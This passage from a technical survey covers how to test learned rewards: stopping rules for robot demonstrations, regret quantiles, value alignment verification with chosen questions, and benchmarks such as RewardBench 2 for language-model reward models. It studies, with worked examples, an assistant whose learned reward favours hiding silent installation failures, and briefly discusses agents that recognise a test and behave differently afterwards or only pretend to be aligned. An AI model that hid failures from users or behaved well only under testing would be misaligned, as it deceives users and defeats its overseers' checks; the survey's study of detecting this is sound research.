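In the grid world and driving tasks, the new test had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold. Across all tasks, it scored significantly higher than the convergence rule, which often stopped too early because a policy can stay the same when successive demonstrations contain similar information. The validation rule's F1 scores did not differ significantly from the new test's, but it needed more demonstrations. The new test's false positive rate stayed below 5% until Trinh and colleagues made about a fifth of the demonstrations suboptimal.

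Eleven people also taught a robot in the grid world and the driving task, with a threshold of 0.3. They did not know which stopping rule was in use, and they rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's final policy matched what they wanted.

| | Bayesian test | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
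| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, even though 14% of their demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. This may be because they chose more informative demonstrations. The study measured satisfaction, not regret, so it doesn't establish how often the test stops too early with human teachers.

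The test also assumes that the robot has the same features as the demonstrator, which may not be true under partial observation. If a kitchen robot has no feature for broken plates, none of its candidate rewards can penalise breaking them. Its posterior may become very narrow, and it may stop requesting demonstrations, even though the true reward was never among the candidates.

### Worst case or posterior quantile

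The installation log example shows how much a posterior quantile can depend on the prior. The comparisons establish that an empty log looks worth 2 points, but every return function in the band predicts the same answers, so updating leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the prior. The table shows three possible beliefs about a silent failure once the value of an empty log is known.

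| Belief about the value of a silent failure | Probability that hiding has a regret above 1 | 95% quantile of regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −10 to 10, equally likely | 40% | 4.5 | 5 |
| Anything from −10 to 0, equally likely | 80% | 4.75 | 5 |
| Close to 0 (normal distribution, standard deviation 1) | 2.3% | 0.8 | 5 |

With a tolerance of 1, the third tester accepts hiding, although hiding has a regret of 5 under the true returns. The tester's belief can still look reasonable, because many learning methods favour small rewards to avoid fitting noise.

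Using the worst case avoids this problem, but the tester may then never accept the learned reward. If the feedback can't reveal some difference in returns that matters for choosing a policy, the largest regret stays above the tolerance no matter how much more of the same feedback the tester collects. Even if the feedback could reveal every such difference, a worst case over every conceivable reward would not shrink. The usual choice models give every choice some probability under any reward, so no feedback completely rules a reward out. The tester therefore has to exclude very unlikely rewards at some confidence level, as the tolerance band does.

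A quantile also doesn't show how severe the worst cases are. The 95% quantile is the same whether the regret in the remaining 5% of cases is 2 or 200. Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. In the first row of the table, the average regret in the worst 5% of cases is 4.75, close to the quantile, but it can be far higher when failures are rare and severe.

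An advantage of the posterior is that it gives the probability that the reward is suboptimal, which is needed to weigh the two mistakes against each other. If accepting a suboptimal reward is nine times as bad as rejecting an acceptable one, the limit for accepting is 10%. In the first row the probability is 40%, far above that limit.

It makes sense to calculate both the largest regret in the band and the 95% quantile of regret under the posterior. If the largest regret is within the tolerance and the posterior puts at least 95% of its probability on the band, the quantile is within the tolerance too. If only the quantile is within the tolerance, the acceptance depends on the prior. The tester should then repeat the calculation with other priors that a critic could reasonably defend, and treat the verdict as undecided if it changes. A prior based on measurements, such as how users valued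 hidden failures in earlier products, gives better grounds for accepting than one chosen for mathematical convenience.

### What to do when the verdict is undecided

An undecided verdict does not mean that a policy's quality falls between acceptable and suboptimal. The hiding policy and honesty were both undecided, although their regrets under the true returns were 5 and 0 respectively. Raising the tolerance to 5 would make both acceptable without improving either policy.

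The tester can first compute the uninformativeness, or at least check some other policies. If one has worst-case regret within the tolerance, the existing feedback is good enough, and the engineers can use that policy or a reward that leads to it.

If no policy passes, the tester should compare the rewards that give the largest and smallest regret, since they differ in whatever the feedback has left open. In the installation example, this is the value of a silent failure. As before, learning that a silent failure is worse than a visible error is enough to accept honesty. To decide on hiding, the tester must learn whether a silent failure is worth less than −2. The tester therefore needs to ask different questions for the two verdicts, and choosing them well can greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed.

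If no more feedback is available, another option Lazzati and Metelli describe is to make stronger assumptions about the existing feedback. For example, assuming that a driver is perfect leaves fewer feasible rewards than assuming that the driver's regret is below some limit, so the calculated worst case can only shrink or stay the same. But if the driver isn't perfect, the stronger assumption replaces an uncertainty that the tester can measure with an error that they can't. Lazzati and Metelli consider stronger assumptions reasonable as long as they are realistic. If no realistic assumption reduces the loss enough, they conclude that the data cannot support the intended use.

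Sometimes a decision can't wait. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of statistical decision theory, describes results by Stoye and Yata on choosing between two options when even unlimited data would not show which is better. In the symmetric cases that Yata starts from, the rule that minimises worst-case regret follows the data where they are informative and otherwise picks each option with a probability of one half. This matches the coin toss in the installation example, which halves the worst-case regret to 2.5. Because that regret is still above the tolerance of 1, the coin toss is not acceptable, even though it is the least risky way to choose between the two policies.

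Keeping an existing system may be better than either. Trinh and colleagues have a second version of their test for this situation, in which the robot stops when it is confident that it improves on a baseline policy by a chosen percentage. In simulations, the test's F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1 for required improvements of 20% to 60%. A percentage is meaningful only if the baseline's return is positive and zero has a fixed meaning. Comparisons can't guarantee this because they leave a constant undetermined. Measuring the improvement in points avoids this problem. For the installation assistant, the gain from replacing honesty with hiding could be anywhere from −5 to 5 points, so a tester who requires a guaranteed improvement would keep the honest version until the full-information check is done.

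## Testing with chosen questions

A household that buys a finished robot may not have access to the feedback its reward was learned from, but it can question the robot before letting it handle the plates. Brown and colleagues call this value alignment verification. They compare it to a driving test, since a few well-chosen questions should be enough to tell an aligned agent from a misaligned one.

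They state the problem in terms of ε-value alignment, the limit on an agent's loss from every starting situation. The tester looks for the shortest test T that meets two conditions for every policy π′ the agent might follow:

- If π′ loses more than ε from some state, P(π′ passes T) ≤ δ_fpr.
- If π′ loses at most ε from every state, P(π′ fails T) ≤ δ_fnr.

The tester chooses δ_fpr and δ_fnr, the permitted rates of false passes and false failures. Brown and colleagues analyse exact verification (ε = 0) for rational agents, which always take an action that is best under their own reward.

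### What to ask

How many questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can answer.

| Question about | Kitchen example | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The points for one broken plate | One equation for the agent's weights |
| Value | The highest return still possible with eight plates left | One equation, after combining several answers |
| Preference | Which of two evenings is better | One inequality |
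| Action | What the robot does with a wet plate | An inequality for each action it did not choose |

If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, d well-chosen questions about rewards are enough to find all the weights. Questions about values also work, because the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the situation that follows. For example, if carrying a plate has a value of 8 and the situation afterwards has a value of 7, the reward for carrying it is 8 − 7 = 1 without discounting (γ = 1).

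Action questions suit a robot that can't report numbers. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that one demonstrated action gives A − 1 inequalities when A actions are available. But an indifferent robot may pick the right action by luck, and a robot that acts well in the tested situations may act badly in others. Brown and colleagues therefore treat short tests of this kind as heuristics.

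### Cutting the space of weights

Suppose the household's true reward is again 1 for a delivered plate and −5 for a broken one, and the robot can follow four policies.

| Policy | Plates delivered, average | Plates broken, average | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Fast | 9.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Sweep everything onto the floor | 0 | 10 | −50 |
| Leave everything on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

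The robot gives a delivered plate the weight w₁ and a broken one the weight w₂. The household prefers the slow policy to each of the others, so the tester can ask three preference questions. The right answers require that

- slow beats fast: −1.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ > 0, or w₂ < −3w₁
- slow beats sweeping: 8w₁ − 10w₂ > 0, or w₂ < 0.8w₁
- slow beats leaving: 8w₁ > 0, or w₁ > 0.

On a graph with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, each condition limits the weights to one side of a straight line through the origin. All three conditions hold in a narrow wedge between the negative w₂ axis and the ray from the origin through (1, −3). A robot is certain to follow the slow policy if and only if its weights are inside this wedge, which is the aligned region.

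| Robot's weights | Slow or fast? | Slow or sweep? | Slow or leave? | Policy it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −5) | Right | Right | Right | Slow |
| (2, −7) | Right | Right | Right | Slow |
| (1, −1) | Wrong | Right | Right | Fast |
| (1, 2) | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Sweep |
| (−1, −5) | Right | Right | Wrong | Leave |

The question about sweeping is redundant. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is below −3w₁, then w₂ is also below 0.8w₁, so a robot that answers the other two questions correctly must also answer this one correctly. With many features, the tester can find redundant questions by linear programming. For each question, the program searches for weights that satisfy all the other conditions but violate this one. If there are none, the tester can drop the question.

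Dropping the wrong question lets many misaligned robots pass the test. If robots' weights pointed in random directions, about 5% of the robots would be in the aligned region. Exactly those robots would pass a test with the questions about fast work and leaving the plates. With the questions about sweeping and leaving, 36% of all robots would pass, including about a third of the misaligned ones.

The right questions also depend on the tolerance. If the household accepts a regret of 1, the fast policy is good enough. The tester should then drop the question about fast work and ask whether delivering a plate is better than leaving it and better than breaking it. This widens the wedge from 18 to 135 degrees. In other problems, the acceptable weights can form a shape that no list of required answers fits exactly, and a short test will then make some errors.

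For longer tasks, the tester compares actions instead of whole policies. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the person's best policy. If a is the best action and b is a worse one, the condition is

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

An environment with 36 states and four actions gives up to 108 such conditions, many of them redundant. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes the redundant ones and then picks demonstrations greedily, each time taking the one that covers the most remaining conditions. The paper uses this method to teach a learner, but a tester can also use it to pick situations for action questions.

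An aligned region found in one kitchen may not be valid in another. Suppose that in a second kitchen the fast policy breaks a plate on 40% of evenings instead of 50%. Its true return rises to 7.6, but the slow policy, with a return of 8, is still best. The robot with weights (2, −7), which passed the test in the first kitchen, gives the fast policy 16.4 and the slow one 16, so it switches to the fast policy and has a regret of 0.4. A robot whose weights are a positive multiple of (1, −5) would be aligned in every kitchen with these two features. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify exact or approximate alignment across infinitely many environments.

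### When people cannot state their reward

Many people could not write down weights such as 1 and −5, but they could say which of two evenings they prefer. The tester can collect these preferences first, use each one to rule out some of the weights the person might have, and then put the same comparisons to the robot. If the robot gives all the same answers, its weights are in the remaining region, but they may still be far from the person's. For example, if the person has compared the slow policy only with sweeping and leaving, a robot with weights (1, −1) gives the same answers to both comparisons but still follows the fast policy.

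Before giving the robot a comparison, the tester should check that all reward functions in the tolerance band give the same answer. If the answers differ, the tester doesn't yet know which is right and needs to ask the person first.

Brown and colleagues tried their heuristic and approximate tests in a wide range of gridworlds and in simulated driving. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the method from scratch in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* and report high accuracy and low rates of both errors with a minimal number of questions. They also extended the gridworld tests to more actions and to rewards that are not a weighted sum of the original features. These results are good evidence that the method works in small environments, where a computer can find the best policy and check the answers, but much weaker evidence that it works for robots whose best policy nobody can calculate.

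### Chosen or random questions

A tester who doesn't know which questions matter can draw them at random. If an agent answers at least 5% of all questions wrongly, its chance of getting 59 random ones right is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if all 59 answers are correct, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 correct answers out of 299. The calculation assumes only that the answers are marked correctly and that the questions are drawn independently from the situations that matter. It doesn't require features, a linear reward or a rational agent.

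However, an error rate does not directly measure regret. In the kitchen example, suppose each random question compares two evenings, and the difference between them in delivered and broken plates points in a random direction on the graph. The chance that a robot disagrees with the household is then the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees.

| Robot's weights | Regret | Wrong answers to random questions | Random questions for a 95% chance of an error |
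|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 18.7% | 15 |
| (1, −2.9) | 1 | 4.3% | 69 |
| (1, −50) | 0 | 5.6% | 52 |

The robot in the second row has an error rate below 5% but the same regret as the one in the first. The robot in the third row is perfectly aligned in this kitchen, but it does worse than the second on random questions because it sometimes disagrees about evenings that don't affect the best policy. The single question about slow and fast work classifies all three robots correctly.

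Random questions also tend to miss rare situations. If a robot breaks plates only during power cuts, which happen on one evening in 100, it has a 55% chance of getting through 59 random evenings without a mistake. A tester who thinks of power cuts can find the fault with one question, but a chosen test may leave out situations the tester doesn't think of. It therefore makes sense to use both random and chosen questions.

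Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared chosen with random feedback for teaching a reward, not for testing one. They generated 50 small gridworlds with the same reward but different layouts and kept ten of them for evaluation. A greedy algorithm chose the most informative environments and then the feedback within them. For comparison, they drew the same amount of feedback at random. The chosen feedback led to zero regret in the ten unseen gridworlds, whether it consisted of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. Random feedback led to substantially higher regret for all four types.

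In a second set of environments, which contained lava, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops. Touching lava carried by far the largest penalty, but two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched it. The simulated teacher usually stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, so the stops gave information about that penalty. These results favour choosing questions over asking random ones, but the teacher knew the true reward and never made a mistake.

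*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) also samples at random, but it draws whole requirements instead of single questions. Each requirement has its own loss function, examples and threshold, and the guarantee covers unseen requirements from the same distribution. This avoids assuming one true reward. As with the 59 questions, the guarantee doesn't establish whether the distribution represents what people want.

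### When an assumption fails

A preference test assumes that the agent acts on the reward it reports. A robot could report the weights (1, −5) and still break plates because it plans badly. It could also give the answers the tester wants. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) models an agent's behaviour as depending on the interaction so far and on any other information it has when it acts. If two agents can tell from that information that they are being tested, they can answer every question identically and behave differently from each other afterwards.

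Action questions remove the need to trust a report, but an agent's actions can also be misleading if it recognises the test. *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025), a blog post, argues that behaviour alone can't expose an AI that only pretends to be aligned, and that testers should look inside it for the function that assigns its real values. The AI could act on that function only if it existed somewhere inside, but finding it may be difficult. The probe that Wen and colleagues used to detect flawed programs did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

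The test also assumes that the robot and the tester use the same features. Suppose the robot's reward function has a third weight, for scratches on the table, and that weight is positive. If the compared evenings never differ in scratches, the robot can answer every question correctly and then ruin the table.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give an example of this in driving. In the recorded trips, a car always stops for people walking dogs, and dogs never appear alone. A learned reward may therefore favour stopping only when a person and a dog appear together, so the car may not stop for a stray dog. Their method, *REVEALE*, queries the agent about how much each feature contributes to its reward in chosen situations. A low weight for dogs reveals the flaw even if the test includes no stray dog, but somebody still has to think of dogs as a separate feature.

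Mahmud and colleagues criticise value alignment verification for detecting a bad reward without repairing it. In their own method, when a person rejects an explanation, the agent offers explanations from other candidate rewards and uses the person's choice to update the reward. They also object that value alignment verification can't check situations that did not occur in training. That objection seems too strong, given the proof about infinitely many environments, but the proof needs conditions that a real tester may not be able to meet.

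For a linear reward, an explanation based on gradients is more useful than a saliency map because it gives the weights themselves, while a saliency map gives only their sizes, without their signs. The household's weights (1, −5) and a robot's weights (1, 5) therefore have the same saliency map. The agent also reports the reward for the situation, which settles the sign here because one delivered plate and one broken plate are together worth −4 under the first reward and 6 under the second.

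People and machines can also understand the same situation differently. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a person in a gridworld heads for one goal because they overlook the notches that would let them reach another. An algorithm that assumes they noticed the notches concludes that they prefer the first goal, but they may prefer the second. A test based on that conclusion would fail a robot that headed for the second goal, even if the person prefers it.

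The tester also has to know the right answers. If each of 20 answers in the answer key has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a perfectly aligned robot disagrees with the key at least once in 33% of tests. Errors are most likely in close comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a return of 8 to one of 7 only 73% of the time, and the majority answer from five people, asked independently, is right about 88% of the time. The tester can ask more people, leave out close comparisons or allow a few wrong answers, but the last two let more misaligned robots pass.

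The wording of a question can also affect the learned reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reworded preference questions so that people's answers would fit a particular choice model. Emphasising the change in expected return led to better-aligned learned rewards, but emphasising regret had no consistent benefit. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) instead uses the learning algorithm to deal with false answers, and extends cutting away rewards to neural networks, where the cuts are not straight.

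### Questions that reveal the hidden part

The marking key can also be unreliable if the tester sees only part of what happened. In the installation example, a clean install and a silent failure both produce empty logs, so if a question shows only the logs, the tester has no basis for marking either answer wrong.

Choosing questions carefully doesn't help if they all concern logs. The comparisons left an ambiguity in the direction (1, −4, 0), meaning that the reward for a clean install can rise by 1 point and the reward for a silent failure fall by 4 without changing the apparent value of an empty log. A question can reduce this ambiguity only if the difference between its two options, written as a vector over the same three outcomes, has a nonzero dot product with (1, −4, 0).

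| Question | Difference (clean, silent, visible) | Product with (1, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty log or error message? | (0.8, 0.2, −1) | 0 |
| Clean install or visible error? | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Silent failure or visible error? | (0, 1, −1) | −4 |

If the product is zero, every reward along the ambiguity gives the same answer, so no number of questions about logs can distinguish an agent with the true returns (5, −10, 0) from one with the dangerous returns (1, 6, 0).

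A nonzero product is necessary but may not be enough. Both agents prefer a clean install to a visible error, so asking them to compare those two doesn't separate them, and the right answer excludes only returns that value a silent failure at 10 or more. The question about silent failures separates the agents because the first prefers a visible error to a silent failure and the second prefers the reverse. It also detects a learned reward that depends only on the log, which gives a silent failure the same 2 points as a clean install.

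For this to work, the question has to give both the agent and the people who supply the right answer a description of what happened instead of the log. Those people only need to be able to say how bad a silent failure would be, even if they couldn't detect one in practice.

Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment contains feature differences that cannot occur in the first, some wrong reward fits unlimited feedback from the first environment but not from both. In a kitchen with a rubber floor, for instance, no evening includes a broken plate, so comparing real evenings cannot test how much weight the reward gives to a broken plate. The tester has to describe a broken plate or move the test to a kitchen with a hard floor.

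When the ambiguity has several independent directions, one revealing question may not be enough. With three directions and two questions, some combination of the three always makes both products zero. The tester then has to check whether changing the returns along that combination could change the best policy, and ask a third question if it could.

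## Testing reward models for language models on held-out comparisons

Value alignment verification works best on small problems, where a tester can write the reward as a few weights or list the policies. A reward model for a language model is a large neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Nobody can list all the answers it might have to score, or find the one it would score highest. Developers therefore mostly use a simpler test, in which they keep some comparisons out of the training data and count how often the reward model's scores agree with the labels.

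Each test item has a prompt, a chosen answer that the label marks as best, and one or more rejected answers. The measure is

accuracy = (items where the chosen answer gets the highest score) / (all items).

If a reward model gives the chosen answer 2.1 and the rejected ones 1.7, 0.4 and −0.3, the item counts as correct. It would count the same if the chosen answer had scored 20, because only the order matters. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 78%.

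### How RewardBench 2 is built

*RewardBench* (2024) used one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, so a reward model that guesses gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses three rejected answers for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked that none of the prompts appear in twenty widely used tests of language models, so shared questions can't explain a correlation with those tests.

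| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question | Rejected answers respond to an altered question |
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models agree |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses a harmful request | Rubrics and manual checks |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is correct | Majority vote and manual checks |
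| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checks the rule |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several correct answers | Manual checks |

The last domain has prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives red 3, green 2 and brown 1.5 meets the first condition but not the second. Training on it would do more to make the language model say red instead of green than to stop it from saying brown.

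The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one from the Focus domain. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 overall. It got 98.4% in the Focus domain but only 66.3% on precise instructions, where the margin of error is about 7 points either way because there are few prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower overall, at 79.5, but did better at mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. A developer who needs a reward model for a mathematics tutor should therefore look at the mathematics score.

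These scores are from 2025, and newer results are not always comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and uses 500 of the other 1,763 items to develop its method, so its scores cover a different set of items.

### From accuracy to a better language model

Developers mainly want to know whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers. They can use a reward model for best-of-N selection, where the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, or for policy training, as in RLHF, with a method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

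To test best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They used each of 113 reward models to select one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing among a few good ones.

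Benchmark scores were a weaker guide to results with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to averages near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different base model than the language model. Training a reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also made the results worse. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the method used to build a high-scoring reward model instead of using the reward model itself.

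Two papers from 2024 had already raised this problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen and colleagues questioned whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it.

### When the right answer depends on the user

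Most items in RewardBench 2 have the same right answer for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular person wants. Each of its 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society comes with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that follows the list and a "rejected" answer that avoids it. Human raters gave the chosen answers at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the asker's wishes and the rejected ones less than 1.5, but the rejected answers still got 4.3 or more for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

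The reward models saw the question and the answers but not the list. The best one, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. When Ma and colleagues gave it the list and the person's earlier questions, it scored between 98% and 99%. The second result may be somewhat inflated, since the same model had written the answers from the same lists. But the difference of more than 20 points shows how much worse a reward model can do when it lacks information about the user, as with the chatbot that didn't know its users' incomes.

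Even the lower figure may overstate how well reward models capture individual users' preferences. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, and reached up to 65% accuracy. They consider this low enough to rule out a shortcut based on style, but it is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ma and colleagues also used six of the reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. They present these correlations as clearly better than those of two older benchmarks. But with only six reward models, a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. They show that their estimate of each reward model's accuracy is precise, but this doesn't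 make up for having so few reward models.

The reward model with the lowest accuracy, about 54%, came second in both selection and training. Another had about 66% accuracy, but PPO training with it made the language model worse. These training runs had no penalty for moving away from the original language model, so milder training might have done less damage.

### Which reward errors do harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on how likely the language model is to give the answer concerned. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, for a simplified language model that answers a single prompt. The model gives each answer a number, called a logit, and answers with higher logits are more likely. If no two answers share features, the logits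 change at the rate

growth of an answer's logit = its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

The average is over the answers the language model currently gives. In one experiment, the language model starts with a 5% chance of giving the best answer (true reward 1), a 50% chance of giving a mediocre one (0.8), and a 45% chance of giving one of three poor ones (−1 each). The average true reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.9.

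| Answer | Probability | True reward | Growth under the true reward | Growth if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Each poor one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and training stalls. With the error, the best answer gains from the beginning. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. They divide errors into the following types:

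| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training may settle on the bad answer |
| A bad answer that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful, because training may stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the average at the start | Usually benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| An answer that the model almost never gives has a wrong score | Benign |
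| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The fourth row holds only for a limited amount of training. For the proof to apply to longer training, the answer must be less likely at the start.

Shang and colleagues also observed stalling in real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to obey two rules at once, one much easier than the other. When they gave it half the reward for each rule, it learned only the easy one. When they rewarded it only for obeying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

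These results suggest changing the accuracy measure. Harm-aware accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the average for the language model's own answers to that prompt, because training is unlikely to make such answers more common. Shang and colleagues tested this measure by training four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models and about 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true reward.

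The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the improvement in true reward, calculated from their published results.

| Language model | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

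Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was the worst guide to improvement for all four language models. For three of them, a higher score went with a smaller improvement. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 would have lost between 6% and 28% of the improvement that the best reward model achieved. Accuracy on the training prompts was also unreliable, and picking by it would have lost between 3% and 26%.

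With 13 reward models, most of these correlations could be due to chance, though the correlation of −0.9 is too large to be. The results also depend on ArmoRM, which was used both to relabel RewardBench 2 and to measure the improvement. Shang and colleagues got similar results for the training prompts with another reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model as judge. They tested only small language models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large ones.

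No single accuracy figure can be enough, because the same reward model can improve one language model and make another worse. InternLM2-1.8B ranked 82.8% of the comparisons on training prompts correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13. It gave OLMo the largest improvement of any reward model, but it made the smaller Llama so much worse that the GPT judge preferred the trained version to the original less than 1% of the time. It was also the reward model that came second in Ma and colleagues' experiments despite its low accuracy. Ordinary accuracy does not depend on the language model being trained, so it can't predict these differences.

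### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write down their reasons before giving a verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use these written reasons to check whether a correct verdict rests on the reasons that people gave. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, noting among other things that the first never mentions the game's name and exceeds the limit.

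OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response too. o3 found three of the four points the experts made, including the missing name and the excessive length. o3-mini found none. It praised the second response for its emojis and for a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. An accuracy test counts both models' choices as correct, but o3-mini might also have preferred a response whose heading was false.

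Wang and colleagues measure this with rationale consistency, the average share of the experts' points that a model also makes. They split the experts' explanations into separate points, asked each model for a fixed number of reasons, and used another language model to match the two lists. Each reason could count for only one point, so a vague remark could not match several. The best of the 19 models they tested reached only about 40%. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency, and o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's.

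Training a reward model only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training the model to give both the right verdict and matching reasons raised consistency to 37%. The two versions gave the right verdict about equally often during training.

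Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to train a language model. On a test of creative writing, the language model scored 69% with the reward model trained on reasons and 62% with the other. On a set of difficult prompts, it scored 21% and 19%, a difference within the margin of error.

Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that other researchers use for an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Their experiments don't show any such pretence. The reasons a model writes may differ from what determined its verdict, so high rationale consistency does not prove that the model judged the answers properly. Most reward models output only a score, so there are no reasons to check.

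### When the labels share the blind spot

If the people who labeled the held-out comparisons saw no more than those who labeled the training data, a reward model can predict their labels perfectly and still be wrong about true preferences, as with the grasping robot.

In the installation example, 88% of users prefer an empty log to an error message, whether or not the log hides a failure. Suppose a tester holds out comparisons between empty logs and error messages, and half of the empty logs hide a silent failure. One reward model has learned the values (2, 2, 0) for a clean install, a silent failure and a visible error, respectively. Another has the true values (5, −10, 0) and receives the full record of each installation, so it can distinguish a clean install from a silent failure.

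| Reward model | Agrees with users who saw only the log | Agrees with people who saw everything |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 88% | About 50% |
| (5, −10, 0) | 50% | Almost 100% |

No reward model can exceed 88% accuracy on the users' labels, because 12% of users disagree with the majority. The true reward does no better than guessing, because it agrees with 88% of users when the installation worked but with only 12% when it silently failed. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the reward model that leads to hiding errors.

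The effect on RewardBench 2 depends on the domain. A persuasive answer can't mislead a program that looks for the letter u. The factuality labels are less reliable, because a false answer can be labelled accurate if both language models miss the error. If each model misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% when their misses are independent, but 20% when they always miss the same ones. A reward model that also misses those errors then gets credit for its mistakes. Malik and colleagues checked some of these labels by hand, but this helps only if the person checking can recognise the error.

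### What the test is good for, and how to improve it

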